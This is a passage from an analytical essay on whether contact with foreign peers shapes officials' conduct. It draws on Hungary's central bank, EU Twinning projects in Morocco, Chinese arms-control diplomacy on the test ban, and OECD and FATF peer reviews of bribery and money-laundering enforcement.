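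The government could replace the economists whom foreign colleagues had trained, so it did not need to change their minds. Some of them may well have kept their professional beliefs after they left. Matolcsy himself had plenty of contact with foreign peers, since the governors of all EU central banks sit on the European Central Bank's General Council. His twelve years on the council had no obvious effect on his policies, perhaps because he owed his position to the prime minister and had little need for his peers' respect.

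The bank has since moved back towards the older model. Mihály Varga, Orbán's former finance minister, succeeded Matolcsy in 2025. He has stopped trying to stimulate growth, is phasing out the subsidised loans and has made price stability the priority again, according to Portfolio's *Varga Mihály* (2026). He says he took over a bank with "significantly damaged" prestige, as 444.hu's *Varga Mihály* (2026) reports, and he has cut its staff to about 1,500.

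The State Audit Office estimates that a network around one of the bank's foundations lost public assets worth hundreds of billions of forints under Matolcsy. He denies that the assets have disappeared, according to Timpul's *Scandal la Banca Națională a Ungariei*. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Notenbank zerlegt das Stiftungsmodell* reported in November 2026 that he was in pre-trial detention.

The return to price stability began while Orbán was still in power, so his party's defeat in spring 2026 cannot have caused it. Varga has said it was needed mainly to restore public trust in the currency and monetary policy, and he often mentions investors. He may also care what other governors think of him, but high inflation and nervous lenders would be enough to explain the return.

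The central bank still depends on politicians. Varga calls independence the basic condition for the bank's success, according to Világgazdaság's *Varga Mihály fontos részleteket árult el az MNB és a Tisza-kormány viszonyáról* (2026). In November 2026 he had to answer questions about a law passed in 2013, when he was a minister, that had allowed the bank's profits to go to the foundations. He said that a minister cannot go against his own government, according to Székely's *Egy miniszter nem mehet szembe saját kormányával* (2026).

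### European civil servants in Moroccan ministries

The European Union's Twinning programme sends civil servants from member states to work in the ministries of neighbouring countries for up to two years. They help rewrite regulations, train staff and reorganise departments along European lines. European rules often require officials to consult the public, publish information and accept outside scrutiny, so local staff might pick up democratic habits while working on subjects such as food safety.

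The political scientist Tina Freyburg tested this in Morocco, an authoritarian monarchy, in the summer of 2008. She surveyed 150 officials, of whom 85 had taken part in one of four Twinning projects. The other 65 did related work in departments without a project. She handed questionnaires in person to everyone in the chosen departments, and about 96% responded.

The officials rated 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight described democratic practice, for example that a civil servant should "make information available to anyone requesting it". Three described the opposite, and Freyburg reversed the scores for these. Each of the democratic statements averaged above 4.2, but the officials also tended to agree that a civil servant should always try to bring the public into line with government policy.

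*Planting the Seeds of Change Inside?* (Freyburg 2012) found that taking part in a project made no significant difference by itself (0.084 points on the five-point scale, standard error 0.074). But among officials who had earlier spent at least six months in a Western democracy, participants scored 0.27 points higher than non-participants. Freyburg suggests that officials need both experiences, because the joint work builds on what they saw abroad.

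Her estimates also allow a less encouraging reading. If we set the score of officials with neither experience at zero, then other things being equal:

- officials who only took part in a project score −0.09;
- officials who only lived abroad score −0.25;
- officials who did both score −0.09 − 0.25 + 0.36 = +0.02.

So officials with both experiences held much the same views as officials with neither. The 0.27 gap arises mostly because officials who had lived abroad but had not joined a project were unusually unenthusiastic about democratic practice.

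The four projects had different results:

| Project | Political sensitivity | Departments | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Low | 5 | 19 months | More support for public participation; more support for transparency among those who had lived abroad |
| Food and plant health | Medium | 2, plus provincial offices | 13 months | More support for public participation, but only among those who had lived abroad |
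| Competition policy | High | 1 | 9 months | More support for accountability, but only among those who had lived abroad |
| Customs | High | 4 | 18 months | None |

The environment project had the clearest effect, at 0.40 points on public participation (standard error 0.10). For food and plant health, participants who had lived abroad scored 0.27 points higher than comparable non-participants (standard error 0.15), but chance could explain the difference.

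Freyburg thinks officials in less sensitive fields have more freedom and are less suspicious of foreigners. Competition policy and customs both touch on corruption and officials' private business interests. The competition project may have succeeded anyway because it involved a single department, whose staff got to know the Europeans and trust them.

Freyburg later reanalysed the same survey with a different scoring method and more controls. *Transgovernmental Networks as an Apprenticeship in Democracy?* compares joint work with two other kinds of foreign influence, long stays abroad and Western news media. This time, taking part in a project did have a significant effect of its own on support for the eight democratic statements. Participants scored 1.69 points higher on a scale from 8 to 40, or about a fifth of a point per statement. Neither living abroad nor following foreign media made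 a significant difference, and an earlier stay abroad no longer strengthened the effect of joint work.

The two analyses therefore differ on whether officials need to have lived abroad first, so it would be unwise to design a programme around that finding. In both, living abroad did not by itself make officials more democratic. Nearly all of these stays were for study or work and lasted at least six months, so the results are not direct evidence about the short study visits that many exchange programmes offer.

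### Why Morocco stayed the same

Freyburg writes that it would be naive to expect authoritarian rule to give way because officials had come to appreciate democratic methods. Most of her respondents were mid-level officials in a strict hierarchy under a powerful monarchy. Officials who began consulting citizens without permission risked being moved to worse posts or losing their jobs. One European project leader said the Moroccans regretted that they could not work the same way outside the programme.

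The change in attitudes was also partial. Participants agreed with the democratic statements more than their colleagues did, but did not reject the authoritarian ones more firmly. The three authoritarian statements formed a poor scale (reliability 0.30), so the survey could have missed a small change. Some participants may have learned which answers Europeans approve of. Freyburg counts this as a form of socialization, and it is close to what Checkel calls playing a role. An official who plays a role for European colleagues has no reason to continue once those colleagues have gone home, and the survey did not measure what anyone did at work.

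The customs project was the only one with no detectable effect, and it was the one where more accountable officials would have threatened powerful people most directly. Moroccan leaders had asked for the cooperation to solve practical problems, and better-run ministries may have made their rule more secure. The Toda Peace Institute's *An Eye on Moroccan Democratisation* still describes the monarchy as a central political actor, if not the most prominent one, and finds that foreign donors' conditions have not helped consolidate democratic practice.

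### Did the training change them?

Freyburg deals with selection among individuals better than Johnson does. She has a comparison group, and almost everyone asked in each department responded. Officials joined a project mainly because their department had one, not because they liked Europe. Her later results also held when she matched participants with similar non-participants.

Freyburg is less able to rule out differences between departments. Of the 41 officials in her sample from the ministry in charge of energy, mining, the environment and water, 32 had taken part in a project. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the environment project from the effect of working on the environment, a field that may attract people who already favour consulting the public. She found no sign that officials in less sensitive fields were more democratic in general, which eases this concern somewhat.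 But she surveyed everyone only once, so nobody knows what the participants thought before the projects began.

Johnson has no comparison group of this kind. She chose her five countries to represent the central banks that the international community could reach early and regularly, so she cannot show how a bank without such contact would have developed. Central banks presumably also sent their keenest young economists on the courses. But most of her subjects had known only a planned economy, and could hardly have been committed to inflation targeting before anyone taught them about it. Selection therefore cannot easily explain where they got their ideas, though it may explain who rose to the top of the new central banks.

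### When training lasts

Both cases suggest that working together matters more than visiting. The Moroccan officials who changed had worked daily with European colleagues on problems in their own ministry, and post-communist central bankers worked with advisers as well as attending courses. There is less evidence that longer projects work better, since nine months were enough in the competition project and 18 months achieved nothing in customs.

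A shared technical language also seems to help. Central bankers agreed about inflation but not about supervision, and they were much more successful at passing on their views about inflation. In Morocco, each successful project changed the attitudes closest to its own subject. Officials setting up an independent competition authority became keener on accountability, and those who worked on food safety with consumer groups became keener on public participation. They seem to have learned these norms as part of doing the job properly, which may be why they did not see them as foreign politics.

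Training can affect policy only if the home agency has some independence, and politicians can take that independence away. The Moroccan officials had hardly any, while Hungary's central bankers had a great deal until a government with a large enough majority removed it. Their training may have contributed to such conflicts with government, because foreign advisers had stressed independence so heavily that, in Johnson's view, many post-communist central bankers learned a caricature of it. Some refused to cooperate with their finance ministries even when monetary and budget policy were working against each other. This often harmed the economy, and it eventually weakened the independence they were trying to defend.

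## Chinese arms control diplomats

Unlike Hungary's central bankers, who had legal independence until their government removed it, Chinese diplomats have always served a one-party state that tells them what to say. Those who worked on arms control in the 1990s negotiated, often with officials of rival powers, over weapons that their leaders considered vital to the country's survival. If the wish to keep foreign colleagues' respect influenced policy even under these conditions, it could probably do so almost anywhere.

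In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston concludes that Chinese officials accepted more limits on China's own weapons between 1980 and 2000 because they were increasingly dealing with foreign counterparts. In a review of the book, Ambrosetti (2010) counts more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous. Because of this, and because China keeps its security policy very secret, other researchers can check little of what the diplomats told Johnston.

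### How China acquired its specialists

China took its seat in the United Nations' disarmament talks in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, in 1980. It had few specialists and habitually denounced arms control treaties. Its delegates had to write working papers and answer technical proposals, so they copied how other delegations did this and replaced speeches with technical argument. Johnston classes this as mimicking, so it is not yet evidence that the delegates cared about their standing with foreign colleagues.

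As the arms control talks became faster and more complicated, the foreign ministry's few experts were the people who could keep up, and they gained influence in Beijing. Ambrosetti describes how they came to lead the coordination between ministries, a role for which they competed with the army and the scientists in charge of the nuclear arsenal. In 1997 the ministry set up a department for arms control and disarmament under Sha Zukang, who had been China's chief negotiator on the nuclear test ban. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) that the department grew while the government was cutting staff elsewhere.

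The army had its own specialists, including Senior Colonel Zou Yunhua, who worked for the branch that buys its weapons. She sat on a group of scientific experts in Geneva and helped negotiate how to verify the test ban. Stanford University published her working paper *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (Zou 1999). Gill and Medeiros saw like-minded groups forming across Chinese agencies by the late 1990s, and more willingness to take foreign advice.

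These officials had a reason to favour treaties that was unrelated to foreign esteem. Each new treaty gave the foreign ministry more work, more staff and more say over the army. Ambrosetti criticises Johnston for separating reputation from material power too neatly, since officials with a good reputation can often command more of the state's resources.

### What China gave up in the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated from January 1994 to August 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. China had tested 45 times and the United States 1,032 times, according to *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014). Scientists need test data to design warheads and to check computer models of them, so a ban would help preserve the American lead.

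Before it accepted the test ban, China had never agreed with other countries to cap its own weapons under verification. It had signed treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but Gill and Medeiros note that none limited its arsenal. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance of the ban a watershed.

Chinese negotiators arrived with several demands that most other delegations disliked, and they gave up or softened them one by one:

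- They wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They dropped this.
- They wanted to keep the right to nuclear explosions for civil engineering. They settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the matter.
- They objected to countries using their own satellites and other intelligence to accuse a suspected violator. The Christian Science Monitor's *Test-Ban Hopes* reported in June 1996 that China resented American insistence on detection methods that others might not have. The final treaty allows such evidence, within limits.
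- They wanted a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 votes, before inspectors could enter a country. The treaty requires 30.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so China could have blocked the treaty. India did block it there, and the treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China was the second country to sign, after the United States. India refused to sign, even though it had long campaigned for disarmament and refusing left it nearly alone. Its refusal shows that isolation did not make signature inevitable for a large developing country.

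### Why China signed

By early 1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France finished a final series in January 1996. In December 1995 China had voted against a UN General Assembly resolution urging a halt to tests. Much of the criticism came from developing countries, whose cause China claimed to champion. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests. President Jiang Zemin replied in July 1996 that he understood their concerns but said there was no evidence of environmental damage.

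When China announced its moratorium that month, it described the decision as partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Zou's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* gives similar reasons: China wanted to give others confidence that it would sign on time, and to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation.

Johnston thinks China's diplomats looked for compromises to avoid condemnation and to protect the country's image as a responsible great power. He looked for rewards and sanctions that might have led China to sign, but does not think they explain its decision. He also thinks joining did not make China more powerful relative to its rivals, and its own army bore the burden.

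Japan's use of aid as pressure is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this argument. Japan suspended part of its grants after a Chinese test in May 1995 and froze government grants in August for the rest of the year. After the test of July 1996, it considered also stopping its cheap loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China had cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to protect its aid. But China kept testing after losing the grants, so that penalty can't have been decisive. The threat to the loans may have mattered more, but Japan made it only around the time of China's last test.

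China may have signed simply because it had finished testing. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, China prevented any agreement before 1996 because it "wished to continue nuclear testing". It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, hours before the talks resumed (Poole, 1996, *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*). *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion piece in The Japan Times, suggested that a technical breakthrough had made further tests unnecessary, though its author did not know what the breakthrough was.

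This explains the timing very well. It explains less convincingly why China signed at all, because China could have stopped testing in 1996 and kept the right to start again. Gill and Medeiros describe deep reservations among China's military scientists and a fractious debate in Beijing, which would be surprising if the weapons programme already had everything it wanted. Leaders who had decided to sign for the sake of China's image may well have let the scientists finish a last series of tests first, much as France had done.

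The United States also "exerted great pressure upon China", Sha recalled, and an American oral history published by ADST (2016), an association that interviews former diplomats, describes France and China as the main targets of pressure during the talks. *Reluctant Restraint* (Medeiros) argues that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence on China's policies against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, and that it helped to develop China's community of specialists. If so, American policy helped to produce the officials whose attitudes Johnston was studying.

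Medeiros's argument works best for exports. In the 1990s the United States wanted China to stop supplying Iran, and almost no other government pressed China to do so. The United States offered to activate a dormant agreement on civil nuclear trade. China cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium plant to Iran, and in 1997 promised in writing to provide no new nuclear help. China also agreed to follow international guidelines on missiles if the United States lifted sanctions. Chinese companies then helped Iran with a missile whose range of 180 km fell below the guidelines' limit, and reportedly sold Iran guidance equipment.

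Gill and Medeiros contrast this with the test ban, where many governments pressed China at once. China kept to the test ban, which it had accepted for the sake of its image, but evaded the commitment it had made in return for rewards. The difference in motive may not explain this, because a breach of the test ban is also easier to detect than a shipment of gyroscopes, for which no comparable monitoring system exists. The disarmament specialist Rebecca Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, writes that the treaty's monitoring stations had detected all three of North Korea's tests up to then.

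### A delegate's standing and a country's image

Concern about China's image is therefore a good explanation for why it signed, but the test series is also needed to explain when. The claim about standing is narrower, because it requires that Chinese delegates wanted the other delegates' respect and that this changed what China did.

Johnston argues that a diplomat who identifies with his country feels criticism of it as criticism of himself. This is plausible, but it makes concern for the country's reputation and concern for his own very hard to tell apart in an interview, since he would report the same discomfort in either case.

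A delegate's standing depends on the few dozen people he negotiates with, who can see whether he is well prepared and keeps his word, while China's image depends on governments and publics that have never heard of him. The critics Chinese leaders answered in public were neighbours and developing countries, and the people who made the final decision had not spent two years negotiating in Geneva.

Delegates could still have influenced the outcome through what they reported home. In Brussels, ambassadors who wanted new instructions asked their colleagues to help them report fierce opposition. A Chinese diplomat who favoured the treaty had the same reason to stress China's isolation, both in his cables home and later to an American professor. Dated cables might show whether delegates recommended concessions before their leaders began to worry about China's image. Without them, there is hardly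 any evidence that the delegates' own standing changed the outcome.

### Two agreements on landmines

In May 1996, during the test ban talks, governments revised an older protocol on landmines. Anti-personnel mines now had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct after a time. China's army, which earned money from selling mines, would have to replace old stocks. In Ambrosetti's summary, Johnston's account of the landmine talks is much like his account of the test ban. In both, diplomats looked for a compromise that would spare China condemnation, and the burden fell on the army. The compromise on mines was fairly generous to the army, since the protocol gave countries up to nine years to comply with the main technical rules.

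The following year more than 120 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines. China refused and still has not joined. Johnston uses this case, together with China's resistance to criticism of its human rights record, to explore when disapproval fails. Ambrosetti reads the Ottawa campaign as weak because it bypassed the usual talks between governments and relied on campaigners who made loud moral demands from outside. Chinese diplomats cared less about these campaigners' opinions than about those of other diplomats, which gives some support to the idea that the effect of disapproval depends on who expresses it.

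China was also one of several powerful states outside the Ottawa Convention. It has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, and other powerful states have not ratified it either.

| Commitment | Which of the other four nuclear powers stayed out | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the test ban | None | Signed in 1996 |
| Revised landmines protocol | None in the end | Joined |
| Ottawa ban on landmines | The United States and Russia | Refused |
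| Ratifying the test ban | The United States; Russia until 2000, and again since 2023 | Has not ratified |

China joined when it would otherwise have been the only nuclear power outside, and stayed out when at least one other nuclear power did too. Four decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and military burden could explain the landmines cases just as well, because a total ban restricts an army with long land borders much more than a rule about metal content does. Still, these decisions fit a concern about China's rank among the great powers better than a concern about what Geneva's disarmament diplomats thought of their Chinese colleagues, since those diplomats would have liked China to ratify too.

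### The ASEAN Regional Forum

Johnston makes his strongest claim about the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian countries have discussed security with China, the United States, Japan and others since 1994. The forum decides by consensus and has no enforcement powers. Chinese officials were suspicious of it at first, partly because they expected the United States to dominate it. In Johnston's account, which he presents as a case of persuasion, those who handled the forum came to believe that countries in the region could make one another safer by cooperating, and argued for this in Beijing.

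Defence white papers are the best-documented result. Other members of the forum, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, had published such papers for years, and in August 1995 the forum called on all members to submit a yearly statement of defence policy. About three months later, China issued a 34-page paper on arms control, though most of its contents were already public. The forum was not the only influence, since the American official Joseph Nye, who had been urging China to be more open, arrived in Beijing just as the paper appeared.

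The reaction abroad was warmer than Chinese officials had expected. Current and former army officials told Gill and Medeiros that many Chinese diplomats then began calling for a fuller paper, more like those of other countries. A foreign ministry official said the idea for the fuller paper came directly from China's participation in the forum. Six or seven experts from the army, the foreign ministry and the government's information office wrote it, with the army in the lead, and timed it for the forum's meeting in Manila in July 1998.

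After praise from abroad, officials asked their own government for more of the conduct that had earned it. This is closer to the claim about standing than anything in the test ban talks, although the praise was for China rather than the officials themselves and came from foreign capitals in general. China also gave up little, because the second paper collected many official positions but revealed hardly anything new about the armed forces. Foreign colleagues could easily see whether China had published a white paper, but it was much harder for them to see what it had left out.

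Ambrosetti doubts that Johnston can prove persuasion from official speeches and press coverage, which show what officials said, not what they believed. He also thinks Johnston never rules out a simpler explanation. China was under American pressure at the time, and a regional forum that decides by consensus was a useful place to resist it. An official could have argued in Beijing for multilateral security on those grounds.

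### What lasted

China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, although it has more than doubled its arsenal. American officials have accused it of testing in secret, most specifically in February 2026, when they alleged a small explosion in June 2020. China denied this. Even if China has kept the moratorium completely, this is weak evidence about the delegates of 1996, since any country that tested openly would encourage the others to resume testing. China also probably gives up less by not testing than it once did. Arnett judged when the treaty was new that better missiles and aircraft already mattered more than better warheads.

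Ratification is a harder test, and China had still not ratified the treaty in October 2025, according to RNA Media's *1996 Moratorium* (2025). Sha blames the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. He firmly believes that China would ratify if the United States did, but nobody has been able to test this.

Sha was still campaigning for the treaty 18 years after he finished negotiating it. He may well have come to believe in it. He also belonged to an international group of eminent persons who promote the treaty, so he was still among people whose respect he would lose if he dropped the cause.

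Transparency was easier for China to suspend. It stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s, to protest against the United States listing its exports to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. It continued to publish defence white papers for two decades.

The wider change of outlook that Johnston described is hard to find among China's experts today. A later study of what Chinese strategists wrote over a decade, summarised in War on the Rocks, found that they generally see arms control in terms of power and national advantage. These strategists are not necessarily the officials Johnston interviewed between 1996 and 2001, or even from the same ministry, and no study has followed those officials since.

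China also remains active in the ASEAN Regional Forum. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the forum an important platform in July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Attends the 32nd ASEAN Regional Forum Foreign Ministers' Meeting*, 2025). But Asialink's *Building peace in Asia* argues that when Chinese leaders now praise an inclusive "Asian way" of handling security, they mean one that excludes the United States, a founding member of the forum.

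## Delegates who review one another on bribery and money laundering

Johnston inferred from interviews and official speeches how foreign criticism affected Chinese diplomats. In an anonymous survey, officials who review one another's countries on corruption answered direct questions about pressure from their foreign colleagues. Most of them feel this pressure, but much of it does not reach beyond them.

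The Working Group on Bribery of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the best-studied of these reviews. The group consists of the 46 parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. Unlike the Basel standards, the Convention is a binding treaty, and it requires each party to outlaw the bribery of foreign officials by its companies. But the group cannot fine a government that fails to enforce the law. Governments have a reason not to enforce it, since a country that prosecutes its exporters may lose contracts to countries that don't.

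### How a review works

When a country is due for review, the group appoints two other countries to lead the examination, and those countries choose the experts (OECD, 2024). In a follow-up review of the United States, Argentina supplied a diplomat and a legal adviser from its anti-corruption office, and the United Kingdom supplied a lawyer from its Serious Fraud Office and an official from its foreign ministry (OECD, 2025).

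The prosecutor starts with a questionnaire, which requires answers from the police and several ministries. The examiners then visit for two to four days, according to the OECD's guide to the current phase of reviews. They also hear from companies, campaigners and academics, and draft a report with the OECD's staff.

The most uncomfortable part comes in Paris, where delegates from all the other countries can question her. They may ask why nobody has investigated a particular allegation, or why her country never answered a request for evidence. She can argue about the wording of the report, but her country cannot veto it, and the OECD publishes it. Later she has to return and explain what has changed.

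If little has changed, the group can write to her minister, send a delegation or make the country repeat the review. It can also ask for the country's ambassador to attend, publicise the recommendations the country has ignored, or bar it from the next phase, according to the OECD.

OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows that the group used several of these measures in March 2025. Denmark had missed the deadlines for two reports. Although its delegates apologised, the group invited Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting. The group also agreed to write to the Norwegian and Spanish justice ministers, and told Poland that its reform plan was insufficient. The group follows up much more closely than the Basel Committee does.

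### Do delegates feel the pressure?

For *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (2021), Jongen sent a survey to 192 of the group's delegates and OECD staff in 2015, and 74 replied. She also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020.

About 76% of respondents thought the group put peer pressure on governments to a large extent or completely, and 51% said the same about public pressure. Of the 61 delegates who answered a question about themselves, 90% agreed that they felt pressure from the group to carry out its recommendations. These figures may be somewhat too high, because fewer than four in ten people replied, and those who took the group seriously were probably more likely to reply.

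A delegate can feel pressure without worrying about her standing. Some interviewees described something close to this worry, such as nerves before a review and colleagues who risked being "mildly ostracised" if they ignored the group's expectations. But the peer pressure they mentioned most often was the threat of having to repeat a review, which takes up the time of officials in several ministries. One called it "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". Another thought that foreign prosecutors would be less willing to help an uncooperative country with its own cases. Some delegates may dread a repeat review because it marks them as failures and others because of the paperwork, but these motives can't be distinguished from the survey.

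Delegates who rated the group's peer pressure highly were not clearly more likely to feel under pressure themselves. The correlation between the two answers was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. Delegates' opinions of how the group affects governments in general may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects the delegates themselves.

### Why some reviews exert more pressure

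Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, compared the Working Group with the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) and the review that monitors the United Nations Convention against Corruption. Jongen received 272 replies from a sample of 558 and conducted 45 interviews. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 4.

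| | OECD Working Group | GRECO | UN review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 43 | 49 | 183 |
| Exerts peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Exerts public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Delegates trust one another | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| All members discuss each country's report | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reviewed country can block its report | No | No | In principle |
| Members check whether the country has acted | Yes | Yes | No |

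Participants in the UN review saw much less pressure than participants in the other two. Differences between the three bodies account for about 12% of the variation in answers about peer pressure and 10% of the variation in answers about public pressure.

Jongen had expected more trust in the smaller groups, but found no difference. This suggests that close relationships do not create pressure unless meetings give delegates an occasion to apply it. Delegates to the UN review never discuss individual countries' reports together, and one said that countries just read out statements. As a result, delegates know little about one another's failings and have no natural moment to raise them.

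Three bodies are too few to show which feature matters most. Jongen, Valentina Carraro and Thomas Conzelmann also compared five reviews, in fields that included human rights and trade. They found that the design of a review, and whether participants accepted that it should involve pressure at all, helped explain how much pressure participants perceived. The subject and the host organisation did not. Many participants in the UN review did not accept that it should involve pressure, and several delegates from outside Western Europe thought its purpose was to help countries learn.

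The two comparisons differ on whether expertise matters. Jongen's interviewees thought career diplomats weakened the UN discussions because they knew too little about corruption to ask hard questions. In the comparison of five reviews, participants' expertise did not explain the differences.

### Why the pressure does not reach the government

Nine in ten delegates report feeling under pressure to act, but Jongen cites an OECD count in which 21 of the 44 parties at the time had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, found that the number of active enforcers fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020.

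Interviewees blamed this mainly on a lack of political will. A justice ministry may cooperate because its staff have to face the group in Paris, while the finance ministry sends nobody and has little to fear. One delegate told the government about a bad report and found that it "hardly caused a stir". Prosecutors also have limited budgets, and voters care more about crimes they can see.

Delegates find the reports useful at home. An official who already wants a new law can show a reluctant ministry that foreign experts have asked for it too. Like the ambassadors in Brussels, she gains an argument, but the group has not changed what she wants.

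### Britain and BAE Systems

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament that the decision rested on security and that commercial interests had carried no weight. His wording mattered because Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest or relations with another state.

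The group expressed serious concern in January 2007, and in March it decided to examine Britain again. In April the Guardian reported that British officials were trying to have the group's chair, the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth, replaced. If so, some of them responded to the group's criticism by targeting its chair. In October 2008 the group published a severe report, which warned that without a new bribery law, trading partners and development banks might need to take extra care in dealing with British companies.

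The criticism did not revive the Saudi investigation. Two campaign groups went to court, and in April 2008 the High Court ruled that dropping the case had been unlawful. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling in July. The SFO's director had told the court that he would have made the same decision even if it breached the Convention, so he evidently put the security argument ahead of his foreign colleagues' opinion.

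Britain did pass a new law, the Bribery Act, in April 2010. It makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery on its behalf, and it replaced offences that were up to 120 years old. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended replacing them in 1998, and the Working Group had been asking for a modern law since well before the BAE decision, but for years neither succeeded.

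Jongen attributes the Act to the group's threat to blacklist British companies. But the Financial Times article she cites for the threat appeared in January 2011, nine months after Parliament passed the Act, while the government was delaying its entry into force. The threat may have helped bring the Act into force in July 2011, but it cannot explain why Parliament passed it. The milder warning of October 2008 could, because it came before the vote. Jongen's earlier study also mentions that the group has been credited with mobilising support for the Act, but the source is Pieth, who chaired the group.

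British newspapers had been publishing allegations about BAE for years, and the court case kept the allegations in the news. The US Justice Department opened its own investigation in 2007. In February 2010 BAE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the US government and to pay $400 million. Unlike the Working Group, American prosecutors could punish the company. However, the bribery bill was already before Parliament by then, so the settlement probably mattered less to the law than the scandal as a whole.

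The scandal seems to best explain when Britain acted, and the group's repeated reports help to explain what ministers did once they had to act. Germany also began to prosecute more bribery cases after a scandal at Siemens, the electronics company. One delegate told Jongen that a large bribery scandal was the best thing to hope for, because governments would then move quickly. There is little evidence that British officials changed their position to regain their foreign colleagues' respect, and the group's warning about British companies gave ministers a commercial reason to legislate.

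### When banks impose the penalty

The Working Group can still make threats of this kind. OECD slides on its procedures list a "due diligence warning", which would advise investors to be more careful with a country that persistently fails to apply the Convention. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, depends on investors and banks much more than the Working Group does.

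The FATF also sends officials to evaluate one another's countries, and its members question one another in closed meetings. Three times a year it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved resources away from listed countries. This made it more expensive for governments to ignore the FATF, and as a result many more countries made financing terrorism a crime.

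A New York bank that handles dollar payments for a bank in a newly listed country has to worry about its own regulator, so it may ask the foreign bank for more paperwork, charge it more or close its account. The foreign bank's executives then complain to their finance minister, who may never have met a foreign evaluator but can get a bill through parliament faster than any FATF delegate could.

Someone who interviewed only the delegate could easily miss this. She might truthfully describe a humiliating meeting, followed by the listing and, six months later, a new law. That sequence would suggest that a loss of standing led to the law, even if the law would have passed just as quickly had her colleagues been polite. Also, most listed countries are not members of the FATF, and their officials usually deal with it through regional bodies, so they have less contact with the people whose respect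 they are supposedly trying to keep.

Morse's evidence does not rule out a role for peers. A listed country also receives a detailed plan and close attention from foreign experts, which could speed up reform even if banks did nothing. To separate the causes, a researcher could compare countries that received equally bad evaluations but differ in how much they rely on foreign banks. If standing among peers were the main cause, these countries should reform at similar rates.

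The FATF has made such a comparison easier. In October 2024 it changed its listing criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and usually to give the least developed countries more time. Some poor countries will therefore face the same criticism from evaluators without being listed. The FATF has also continued to change the grey list, adding Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands in June 2025 and removing Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October after they completed their plans.

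South Africa belongs to both the FATF and the Working Group on Bribery, so its officials were already meeting with their foreign peers when the FATF put the country on a public list in 2023. Membership had not been enough to make the government fix the problems the FATF had found in time. IOSCO had also resorted to a public list, but a country can lose business by being on the FATF's.

### The leading enforcer changes course

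For most of the Working Group's history, the United States was the country that pressed the others to do more. It had banned foreign bribery in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and lobbied for the Convention. In 2020 the group praised its record, according to Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts to Improve FCPA Enforcement*. Jongen's earlier study found that American delegates owed their influence to this record, large delegations, careful preparation and a seat on the committee that steers the group. Some other delegates thought the Americans had too much.

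On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Act, saying this would help American business and national security. The pause was a rare test of what happens when the most active member of a peer group publicly stops doing what earned it respect.

The American delegates gave an oral update at the March meeting, where other members expressed concern. Press reports mentioned in Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) indicate that some members questioned whether the order violated the Convention. The group asked the United States to report back in June. This was milder than the letters it agreed at the same meeting to send to ministers in other countries, but those countries had been falling short for years and the American order was a month old.

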